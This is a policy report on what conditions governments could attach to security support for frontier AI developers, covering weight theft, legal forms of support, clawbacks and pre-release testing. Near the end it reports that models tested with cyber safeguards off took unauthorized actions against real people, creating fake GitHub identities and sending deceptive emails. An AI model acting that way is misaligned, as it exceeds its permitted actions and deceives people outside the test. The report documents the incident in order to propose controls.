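# Conditions governments could attach to subsidized security for frontier AI developers

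## What governments can offer to secure AI developers, and why they might ask for something back

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal their models, and even a rich private company lacks the secret intelligence and legal powers to hold off a determined state on its own. Governments have therefore begun to offer security support, which is anything of value that a government gives a developer to protect its models. In return, governments often want to attach conditions, which are duties or rights that the developer accepts in exchange for the support. These can range from letting officials test a model before its release to giving the state a seat on the board.

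### What there is to steal

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives good answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy for misuse, block its users, stop the thief from training away the safeguards, or take the file back.

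How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model would help someone develop a biological weapon, and Google tightened its security because a Gemini model was getting close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. Both cases come from *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American research organization RAND.

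A rival can sometimes use distillation instead of stealing a model's weights. It sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chinese labs had put millions of queries to American models for this purpose, according to White House statements of April 2026 recounted in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Securing the weights does nothing to prevent distillation. Developers defend against it by spotting suspicious accounts and patterns of use, so a support package that covers both threats has to include two rather different kinds of defense.

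RAND's scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights comes from an earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can stop most professionals looking for an easy target, and at SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should hold against the routine operations of the leading state hacking services, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the best of those services. Mitch and colleagues match the levels to government work. SL1 to SL3 would be enough for a model that handles personnel records, a model that works on law enforcement data would need SL4, and one that reads Secret and Top Secret material would need SL5.

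A company can mostly buy the security it needs up to about SL3. Above that, it has to know how a particular foreign intelligence service works, what it is after and whom it may have recruited, and other intelligence services hold most of that knowledge. A company cannot run agents abroad or check job applicants against counterintelligence files. Some of the necessary technology is also unfinished. When the RAND team compared the 126 security measures for SL2 to SL4 with the main published standards, it found that several had no formal standard, including monitoring how staff and software interact with the weights.

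### The kinds of support

Cash and tax relief are the simplest kinds of support. The United States offered both to chipmakers through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided grants for new factories and a tax credit on the investment. AI developers could spend the money on guards, hardware and security engineers, but the largest already have plenty of it, so cash helps smaller companies most.

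Governments could also offer secure sites. In January 2025 an executive order made federal sites available for AI data centers, a step that the think tank CNAS described as a beginning. The aim then was to build computing capacity faster, but the government could use the same approach to house a developer's machines on fenced military land.

Threat intelligence is probably the kind of government help that developers would find hardest to replace. Mitch and colleagues describe how sharing it might work during a phishing campaign, in which attackers send staff fake messages to get their passwords. The intelligence agencies write a "tearline", a version of the warning that leaves out secret sources. One lead agency passes it to the developers' security teams, who search their systems for traces of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the names and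 sends the combined findings to the intelligence agencies, which send more detail to the companies that found something. The alternative is to give some of a developer's staff security clearances. They can then read much more, but only in secure rooms, and they can tell few of their colleagues what they read.

Governments can also vet staff. The US already does this for private employers in other industries. Port workers undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks, and a screening program for chemical plants, now lapsed, identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. For AI developers, the worry is espionage, which requires a deeper check. The agency that runs clearance investigations has a large backlog, and full clearances are open only to US citizens, which is a problem in a field that relies heavily on foreign-born researchers.

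Governments can also run test attacks, in which a "red team" plays the part of a foreign intelligence service and tries to break in. Commercial firms sell this too, but their engagements typically last two or three months, while CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months on a single federal agency. Some military red teams also work from classified reports on how China or Russia operates. Defense contractors and critical infrastructure companies can get such services free, and the RAND team would extend them to AI developers. It notes that the red teams are short of staff, that CISA's lost people in early 2025, and that developers may not want officials inside their networks finding weaknesses that could invite more scrutiny. As a first step, it suggests a "purple team" exercise, where attackers and defenders openly work together.

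That reluctance matters when governments decide what to ask for in return. Some kinds of support give the government something valuable before anyone has negotiated a condition. For example, a red team that breaks into a developer's systems learns how weak the developer's defenses are.

The last kind of support is joint research on defenses that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. One example is confidential computing, which keeps weights inside an isolated part of the hardware even while the model is running. Another is a limiter on how fast data can leave the building. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, copying them all over a connection that lets out a million bytes a second would take more than eleven days, which gives defenders a fair chance of noticing. Governments can pay for trials of these defenses or be their first large customer.

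### What Washington offers now

The main American offer dates from June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. The officials were the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting, research that companies "cannot undertake alone", better physical and cyber protection for data centers, and technical support like that for defense contractors.

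Section 4(c) offers all of this help in kind, with no cash or tax relief, and sets no price. The help is not guaranteed, because the section uses the word "may", everything depends on Congress providing the funds, and the closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce in court. A developer that gave the government something permanent in return, such as a veto over its decisions, would be getting help that the government could withdraw at any time.

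Another part of the memorandum may attach an unstated condition to this support. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, one of which is that no vendor may be able to switch off an AI system the armed forces rely on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), identified this as a key point for contractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so the drafters evidently foresaw that an agency might want to keep exchanging warnings with a company it had otherwise cut off. But an exception expires and requires a written report to the White House, so a developer that depended on one could not count on continued support.

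The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and no partnership under section 4(c) had become public by early December. That is weak evidence that none exists, since agencies have reasons to keep such arrangements quiet. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, had reported in August that the administration and companies were working on safety measures in secret. A new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", did appear on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). CISA has no visible part in it, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA is not among the agencies in section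 4(c) either, though it is one of the few with a red team that already works for private companies.

### What developers have asked for

RAND made the best-known attempt to find out what developers need. Between January and March 2025, Mitch and colleagues held 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity field, asking which security measures AI companies found hardest and where the government could add something unique.

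Interviewees complained mostly about information. They said that what the government shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that so many agencies are in touch with companies that nobody knows whom to call. One industry expert thought the government sent too much tactical data, such as technical traces of particular attacks, which companies can often get for themselves. Executives lacked an assessment of whether foreign states were targeting their models, and how aggressively, which they needed to decide how much to spend on security.

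The sample of seventeen is small, and it has more serious problems. Few of the interviewees were current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials declined to take part because a new administration was arriving. In the chapter on government help, every interview cited is with an industry expert on March 12, 2025. The recommendations on vetting and red teams rest mostly on RAND's analysis and on precedents from other industries. They may well be right, but they are poor evidence of what developers would accept, let alone what they would pay for it.

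In its public submissions to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies, faster clearances for people in the industry, and technical standards for confidential computing. These requests are self-interested, but they are consistent with the interviews, in which information came first, and none of the three is for a subsidy. The complaint about too many contacts is also relevant to section 4(c), which puts four officials in charge and asks agencies to coordinate only "when practicable".

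### What counts as a condition

A regulation binds a company whether or not the company takes anything from the state. The Atomic Energy Act and the regulations under it, for example, require operators of nuclear power plants to meet security rules. In the United States, a regulation normally needs a statute behind it, and statutes can lapse. The statutory authority for security rules at chemical plants expired in 2023, and CISA has been unable to enforce them since.

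In an ordinary purchase, the government buys something for its own use and sets terms to protect that use. Defense contractors, for example, must meet cybersecurity standards for the sensitive defense information on their systems. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers instead.

A condition on security support partly resembles a purchase and partly a regulation. The developer can refuse it, as with a purchase, but the government is not buying a product, and the condition governs how the developer runs its own business, as a regulation would. A developer that breaches the condition usually loses the support and may have to repay it.

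A voluntary promise is different from a condition. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord containing what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as voluntary commitments on AI safety. If the government later withheld threat intelligence from a signatory that had broken its commitment, that commitment would have become a condition, whatever the accord said. The difference depends on what the developer loses by refusing. If refusing would ruin the developer, for example because no customer would deal with an unprotected company, the condition works much like a regulation, even though no legislature has passed it.

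### The case for asking

The plainest reason to ask for something back is that the support is worth money to the developer. Model weights are a developer's most valuable property, and it has its own reasons to guard them. Without conditions, the public may pay for security the developer would have bought anyway, while the developer spends the savings on training its next model. This is a real danger in an industry where Mitch and colleagues describe companies as racing each other and tempted to treat security as a cost that slows them down. Requiring the developer to maintain its own security spending, or to fix the weaknesses a test attack finds, would help ensure that the support adds to the developer's own efforts rather than replacing them.

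Governments also want information from AI developers. NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*), and private companies make the most advanced models. In August 2026, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials need some of this information to help developers well, since they can hardly defend a system they have never seen.

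The last and least comfortable reason is leverage. Executive Order 14409, under which companies let the government examine models before release, relies on consent because no statute requires the examination. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* leaves open whether Congress will tie such reviews to government contracts or export approvals. The administration does not seem eager to regulate either. Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director* that on October 1 the director warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry. Security support is one of the few things officials can offer in exchange for more than companies will volunteer. Critics can fairly object that this lets officials get from companies what Congress has declined to require.

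### The case against

One objection to attaching conditions is that they defeat the purpose of the subsidy if they scare developers off. If a hostile state steals a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, most of the damage falls on people who have nothing to do with the developer. Security strong enough to prevent this is close to what economists call a public good, one whose benefits reach everybody whether they pay or not. Companies tend to buy too little of it, which is the reason to subsidize it.

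In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, an article in the online journal Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. This view leaves little room for bargaining over conditions, since a government does not ask a port for concessions before defending it against missiles. But it also counts against letting developers refuse. If the decision is not a private one, the natural tool is a law that sets a minimum level of security for all developers, and voluntary support with conditions looks like a second-best choice until such a law exists.

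Nobody has measured how many developers conditions would drive away. The RAND team warns that overly strict requirements could discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme, but this is its judgment rather than a finding. There is some indirect evidence in the same study, which notes that industry made little use of many of the information-sharing forums that the federal government has set up. Joining those forums mainly took time and trust, so governments can't assume that developers will accept whatever conditions come with security help.

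Suppose that securing a developer is worth B to the public, and that attaching a condition adds a further value V but creates a chance r that the developer will refuse the offer. Ignoring the cost of the support, the offer is worth B without the condition and (1 − r)(B + V) with it, so the condition is worth adding only if V exceeds rB/(1 − r). This means the condition must be worth more than about 11% of the security benefit if the chance of refusal is 10%, and more than the entire benefit if the chance is 50%.

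Even this overstates the case for conditions if several developers have models of similar ability. A foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one of them, and it will target the least protected. If four companies accept subsidized security and a fifth refuses because of the conditions, the country may not be much safer than before.

These considerations count more against some conditions than others, because r depends on what the government asks for. Requiring developers to fix the holes found by a test attack should put off few serious ones, since they would want to fix them anyway, and without that requirement the test is largely wasted. Requiring a government seat on the board is much more likely to make developers refuse the offer, and it would not make a red team or a threat warning more effective.

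## Choosing the legal form of the support

NSPM-11 calls the security help it offers "partnerships", a word with no fixed legal meaning. A partnership could be a memorandum that either side may end at any time, or a contract that the government can enforce in court. The legal form determines who has to approve the deal, which conditions officials can put in it, and what they can do if the developer breaks one.

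### Memoranda

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. An agency can usually sign one under its existing powers, since no money changes hands, and it normally includes a clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights. Officials can therefore write almost anything into it, including duties that a developer would refuse in a binding document. If the developer breaks one of these duties, the agency can stop helping, but it can't collect a penalty or get a court order.

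Withdrawing security support is an awkward way to penalize a developer that breaks the conditions. If an agency stops sending threat warnings, the developer's model becomes easier to steal, and most of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. The developer knows this, so it has good reason to doubt that the agency would withdraw the support.

### Grants and the CHIPS Act precedent

A grant gives money for a public purpose. If the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work, it uses a cooperative agreement instead, but the rules are much the same. Congress must have authorized the program and provided the funds.

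The closest precedent is the CHIPS Act money for chip factories. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The department pays companies in stages as they reach milestones, so it always has some money left to withhold. Award terms set out by NIST, Commerce's standards institute, also let the department disallow costs, suspend or end an award, demand money back, and start proceedings to bar a company from future federal awards.

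The act adds three duties to repay, known as clawbacks. If a project misses its target dates, Commerce recovers a growing share of the award, up to all of it, though it can waive this for delays the company could not foresee or control. Commerce takes back the whole award if the company knowingly does joint research or licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that Commerce had already told it raises security concerns. The third clawback enforces a ten-year promise not to materially expand chipmaking in China and a few other countries, with limited exceptions. A company that breaches the research or expansion limits also owes interest, as Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* explains.

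An AI version might let the government take back the support if a developer gave model weights to a listed foreign company. The word "knowingly" is worth copying because it protects a developer whose weights were stolen by a spy. The advance warning is also worth copying, so that developers know which dealings are off limits.

Commerce also required any company that received more than $150 million in direct funding to give the government part of any returns above the company's own projections, as Fierce Electronics reported in *CHIPS Act app process kicks off for $52B in federal grants, loans*. The same requirement could address the worry that taxpayers are paying for security that a rich developer would have bought anyway. It would not protect the weights, so it can only supplement the security terms.

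Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or property. CHIPS recipients must also report suspected violations by their own staff. But the Act is poorly suited to cases where a developer receives only services, such as threat warnings or test attacks, because the developer may never have claimed any money or property. Most of what section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers is services of this kind.

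The chip program also shows how slow grants can be. President Biden signed the act in August 2022, and Commerce announced the first final award in September 2024. Another twelve companies signed preliminary agreements, but as of June 2026 public records showed no final award for any of them. Developers can release and replace several generations of frontier models in that time.

The terms also don't always last. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to renegotiate the awards, and the commerce secretary told senators that federal money worth "4% or less" of a project seemed more appropriate. Micron and TSMC raised their planned investment, which brought their awards below that share. Intel gave the government equity and no longer has to meet its project milestones. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced,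 so nobody knows how a full clawback would work. Intel's case suggests that officials can trade away conditions their predecessors negotiated, although conditions that Congress has written into law are harder to trade away.

### Procurement contracts and other transactions

An agency can sign a procurement contract without a new statute, as long as it has funds and is buying something it needs. It would usually be buying the use of a frontier developer's model. The agency can insist on security terms that protect its purchase, but it has a weaker case for terms about models it isn't buying.

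If the developer breaches the contract, the agency can withhold payment, demand a fix, or terminate for default and charge the developer the extra cost of a replacement. It can also record the failure in a performance file that other agencies read before awarding contracts, and start debarment, which usually lasts up to three years. False invoices fall under the False Claims Act. The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, but it then pays for the work done so far.

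An "other transaction" is a binding agreement that is exempt from most of the rules for contracts and grants. An agency can use one only if a statute specifically authorizes it. The Defense Department has had this authority for decades, mainly for research and prototypes, and NIST uses a separate authority for a program on sustainable chip materials. This form suits the joint research that section 4(c) mentions, for example on hardware that keeps weights isolated while a model runs. The two sides can negotiate who owns the results, who may inspect the work, and how either can leave.

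The drawback is that the usual protections don't come automatically, so if officials forget to write a repayment clause, they may not have one. But the freedom also lets the government add terms in its own favor. When Commerce opened a new round of chip research funding in 2025, applicants had to consider that it might demand equity, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025).

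### Leases of federal land

The most detailed security terms that any US administration has drafted for AI developers are lease terms. They come from *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025. The order required the defense and energy secretaries to look for at least three sites each where private companies could build frontier AI data centers.

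Tenants would have had to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that explicitly covered model weights, report their investors, and limit the role of anyone to whom either secretary objected on security grounds. They would also have had to give national security agencies access to models on terms no worse than market rates. In return, they would have received land and a route through the permit process, but no money. They would have paid all the costs, including market rent.

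The order also required each data center's owner or operator to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, on research and testing of the models at the site. This put force behind an otherwise voluntary document, because a tenant that refused to sign would have broken its lease. But the tenant only had to sign, so it could then have cooperated very little unless the memorandum specified which models the institute would test and when.

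The security standards also had a gap, because they applied only to weights that a company developed, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there. They did not apply to a model that the same company trained and kept elsewhere.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to offer federal land and allows for loans, grants and tax incentives, but has no terms on the security of model weights. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* reports that the Energy Department opened bidding for four sites between September and October 2025. The Biden terms had been revoked by then, so nobody learned whether developers would have accepted them.

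The general terms for the new leases in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, set no standard for guarding model weights. They let officials enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, and they bar the tenant from transferring the lease without written approval. When the lease ends, the tenant must clear the site and restore the land, with a bond to cover the cost, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings without paying for them. One of the two areas lies outside the fence of the national laboratory next door and has no security protocols of its own, so being on federal land would not by itself make a model there safer.

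For a company that has built a data center on the site, losing it is probably too severe a penalty for a late report or a missed patch, so a lease also needs smaller penalties, such as extra rent or a pause in expansion. Leases also last a long time. The offer for the Idaho site has an operating period of ten years or more, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Today's security standards will be out of date against the attackers of the 2030s, so a lease should require the standards "as amended".

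The tenant may not be the developer, either. In July 2026 the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). A frontier developer that rented computers there would be Amentum's customer and would owe the government nothing under the lease. Amentum would have to impose any duty to protect model weights through its own contracts.

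While the Biden order was still in force, the Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones" as another way to tie federal help to security. The government would speed up permits and make financing available for power plants, and AI companies would accept security requirements in return. The requirements would start from existing standards for defense contractors and government cloud services, which the institute admits are incomplete against the best attackers.

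### Loans and tax credits

Congress must authorize a loan or loan guarantee and cover its expected cost. The lender can write conditions into the loan agreement as covenants and, if the borrower breaks them, stop further payments, demand early repayment or seize collateral. These covenants normally last only until the borrower repays, so a developer with access to cheap private financing could refinance to escape them. This makes a loan poorly suited to duties that should last for years. Combining forms of support can also cause legal problems. For example, bidders at Oak Ridge who want an Energy Department loan as well as a lease must explain how they will comply with a rule against double federal benefits.

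A tax credit leaves almost no room for bargaining. Congress writes the conditions into the tax code, every company that meets them gets the credit, and the tax authority takes the money back from those that break them. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022) notes that recipients of the chip credit face limits on expansion abroad similar to those on grant recipients. Tax officials can check where a factory is, but they are poorly equipped to judge whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service, so a security credit would need a simple test, such as a certificate from an approved inspector.

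### A statute, and RAND's four approaches

Congress can also pay for security and require it in the same law. Mitch and colleagues described the regulatory half of such a law in detail. A rebuilt CAISI would inspect developers and set security standards for them based on how much computing power they use in training. A developer that failed an inspection would first get a correction plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 to fix moderate ones. If it still didn't comply, it would face fines, public exposure, and in the worst cases a halt to training.

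This is the strictest of four approaches the RAND team compared. In another, the government would use a White House policy memorandum and a new clause in the purchasing rules to authorize developers to serve federal agencies if they met security standards. A third would leave certification to an industry consortium. The last, self-regulation with voluntary help from government, most resembles a set of memoranda. In the table's last column, "light" means a high RAND score on minimizing burden.

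| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgments, which the team drew partly from seven existing US security schemes, and they aren't entirely consistent. In the study's longer comparison, for instance, the burden of industry certification is moderate. The imagined statute comes out ahead on security, with a "high", mainly because it covers every high-risk developer, including those that want nothing from the government. Its standards aim at SL3 to SL4, whereas the federal-use scheme goes up to SL5 for the most secret work.

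The federal-use scheme scores lower because developers can stay out of it. Its main attraction is federal business, so a developer will join only if that business is worth more than the cost of the security terms. Each stricter term raises that cost, and at some point the developer is better off staying out, which leaves the government with no security terms at all. A statute can set stricter terms without this risk because developers that don't comply face a fine.

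The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it comes from small defense contractors, which often have no security staff. These contractors, especially startups with fewer than 50 employees, say that security rules keep them out of federal work, and some give it up altogether. A frontier developer has plenty of security staff and would be more likely to refuse support over control or delay than over cost. The study can't show at what point a large AI company would refuse.

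### One duty in three documents

Suppose a government wants this promise: "The developer shall report any theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it." A developer discovers on March 1 that someone has copied its weights, but does not report the theft by the March 4 deadline. On March 22, the government learns of the theft from a source abroad.

If a developer breaks a promise made in a memorandum, officials can confront the developer, stop the support and perhaps tell the public, but they cannot recover money or sue. Stopping the support would also leave the developer's next model less protected, just after a theft has shown that the developer is worth attacking.

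The same reporting duty could instead be a condition of a $40 million grant, paid in four equal installments. In this example, the government paid two installments before the theft. On March 10 the developer requested the third, certified that it had met every condition, and received the money. The government can now withhold the last $10 million and end the grant. If the terms include a clawback of the whole award, it can also recover the first $20 million. For the third installment, it can sue under the False Claims Act for up to $30 million plus penalties, if it can prove that the developer knew the certification was false and that the reporting duty was material to the decision to pay. An express statement in the grant that the government would not pay unless the developer met this duty helps show that it was material, though a court may not treat the statement as decisive. In total,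 the developer could lose about $60 million before penalties. Without the clawback clause, it could lose $20 million less.

Under a procurement contract, say one that pays $40 million a year for the use of a model, the agency can terminate for default. If a replacement costs $50 million, the developer owes the difference. Invoices that the developer sent after March 4 might count as false claims, and the breach goes into its performance record. But an agency that depends on the model may not want to lose it, which weakens the threat of termination much as in the memorandum. The standard defense clause already requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it mainly protects government information and the systems that hold it. A theft of weights from a separate commercial system could fall outside the clause, so the contract has to name the weights.

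These remedies work only if the government discovers the violation. If the chance of discovery is p, the penalty is L, and an honest report would cost the developer C in lost customers and reputation, the developer does better financially by staying silent whenever pL is less than C. If the penalty is the grant's $60 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected penalty is $15 million. Reporting could easily cost a company worth many billions more than that. The False Claims Act somewhat improves the odds of discovery because it lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

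Even a statute can set too low a penalty for hiding a theft. In the scheme that Mitch and colleagues imagined, which has the same 72-hour deadline, a delayed report is a moderate violation with a fine of $100,000 to $500,000. Willful negligence is a critical violation, with a fine that starts at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. Failing to report a theft for eighteen days would therefore cost a company at most $500,000 as a moderate violation but $100 million as a critical one, subject to a cap tied to its revenue. The law should state explicitly that hiding a theft belongs in the top category.

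### Repayment, expiry and exit

Repayment is harder to arrange when the support is not money, because a developer can't give back a test attack or a warning. The two sides can agree at the start what each year of help is worth, and make the developer owe that sum after a serious breach of the agreement. Repayment could be scaled as in the chip clawbacks, which recover part of the money for delay and all of it for deliberate dealings with a prohibited partner. The clause should apply when a developer conceals a theft or fails to fix weaknesses it knew about. It should not apply to a theft alone, since a developer that loses its funding when it reports a theft has a reason to hide it.

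Each condition should expire when the reason for it no longer applies. A duty to fix security flaws that a red team found can end when the fixes pass a second test. A duty to guard a model's weights should last longer than the support, because a stolen model would still be dangerous after the support ends. That duty can reasonably end once anyone can download equally capable models for free. The developer also needs protection in case the government stops providing the promised help. The Oak Ridge terms make any payment by the Energy Department depend on Congress providing funds, and section 4(c) has the same weakness. A fair agreement would therefore suspend the developer's continuing duties if the help stopped for, say, 90 days, except the duties to report thefts and keep government secrets.

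An exit clause matters most when the government houses the weights. A developer that has to leave a secure site in a hurry must move its most valuable files to a place that may be less secure, when foreign spies may well know about the move. Both sides should give long notice, perhaps six months, and agree in advance where the weights will go and how the developer will wipe the old machines. The agreement should also require the developer to get a buyer's signature before selling the weights or itself, because otherwise the conditions would not bind the buyer.

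## Giving the government access to models before release

In pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a model before the developer releases it. The United States has more practice with this than with most other conditions a government might attach to security support, because five developers already let officials test their models, with no known security help in return. A support agreement could require developers to allow this testing. It could also focus the tests on how much damage a thief could do with the model, which is the most important question for security. SL5 protection makes sense only for models that would be dangerous if stolen, and testing could help identify them.

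### What developers already agree to

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, runs the longest-standing program. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda of understanding, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings.

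CAISI's instability makes it a risky basis for a long agreement. By November it had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted.

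President Trump created another route on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. The developer and the government choose them together. The arrangement is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

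The order left the details to a framework, which officials reviewed with the large AI companies at the White House on August 4. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people whom officials briefed.

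Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models. If an American support agreement promised the US government exclusive early access, it could unintentionally end that testing, so the drafters should list the allied bodies that may still test the models.

### Which models the duty covers, and who decides

Under the order, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order lets developers ask whether a model qualifies but does not require them to, so the process also depends on developers coming forward.

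If the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, nobody outside the agency is there to catch its mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on money from developers, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Outside assessment would take time, but it seems worth some delay because the NSA itself wants access to these models.

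Developers also need to know whether the requirement will apply to a model before they spend months on it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long used simple, published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act has one of 10²⁵. A developer can calculate this figure in advance, but it can also stay just under the threshold, or add abilities with very little extra computing by training the model further after the main run. De Mooy would therefore use the number only to decide which models need a closer look.

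The August framework appears to be vaguer. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition, according to Axios' *Scoop* and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some smaller companies told the press and officials' critics that they fear customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

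Defining which models the government can access is easier in a support agreement than in a national framework, because the agreement binds one known company. The agreement can cover "any model that outperforms the developer's best released model on the agreed tests", and the parties can list the tests in an annex. It should also cover large improvements to a model that officials have already examined.

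The duty to give the government access to a model should start when the developer begins using it regularly inside the company or prepares to release it, whichever comes first. If only a release triggered the duty, a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year without any test. That model would be just as attractive to a spy as a released one, perhaps more so, and the government would be helping to guard it without knowing what it could do. Testing before release is especially valuable when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

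### How much of the model testers get

The most limited form of access is the ordinary customer interface, where testers send questions and read the answers. This shows what the public could do with the model while its safeguards are in place, and it reveals few of the developer's secrets. But testers learn little about what a thief could do with the model, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

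Testers can learn much more about what a thief could do with a model from a version with reduced safeguards, because it answers requests that it would otherwise refuse. Developers already frequently give CAISI such versions, according to NIST. This should be the standard for security support, since a version with reduced safeguards is closest to what a foreign intelligence service would have after stealing the model.

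These tests carry risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reported that the institute attributed the actions to a few connected behaviors and is building new network controls and live monitoring. An agreement should require such controls before testing starts. It should also make the government responsible for damage that its own test setup causes, because a developer could otherwise be sued over something its model did in a government laboratory.

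Handing over the weights gives testers the most freedom. They can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, study its inner workings, and run test questions without the developer seeing them. But handing over the weights also creates another copy that could be stolen. Testers can answer most questions about what a model can do by using the interface and the reduced-safeguards version, so the agreement should limit transfers of weights to tests that officials can't run any other way, and require a senior official to explain the need in writing.

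### Where testing runs, and how the government guards what it holds

If testing runs on the developer's machines, the weights stay where they are, but the developer may be able to read the test questions. Some questions are secret because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain real knowledge about the weapon. If testing runs on government machines, the questions stay secret, but the developer has to trust the government with the weights, its most valuable property. Confidential computing, the isolated hardware described earlier, could in principle let the tests run without officials being able to copy the weights or the developer being able to read the questions. Until it works at the scale of frontier models, the parties could run ordinary tests at the developer's site and only the secret ones in a classified facility.

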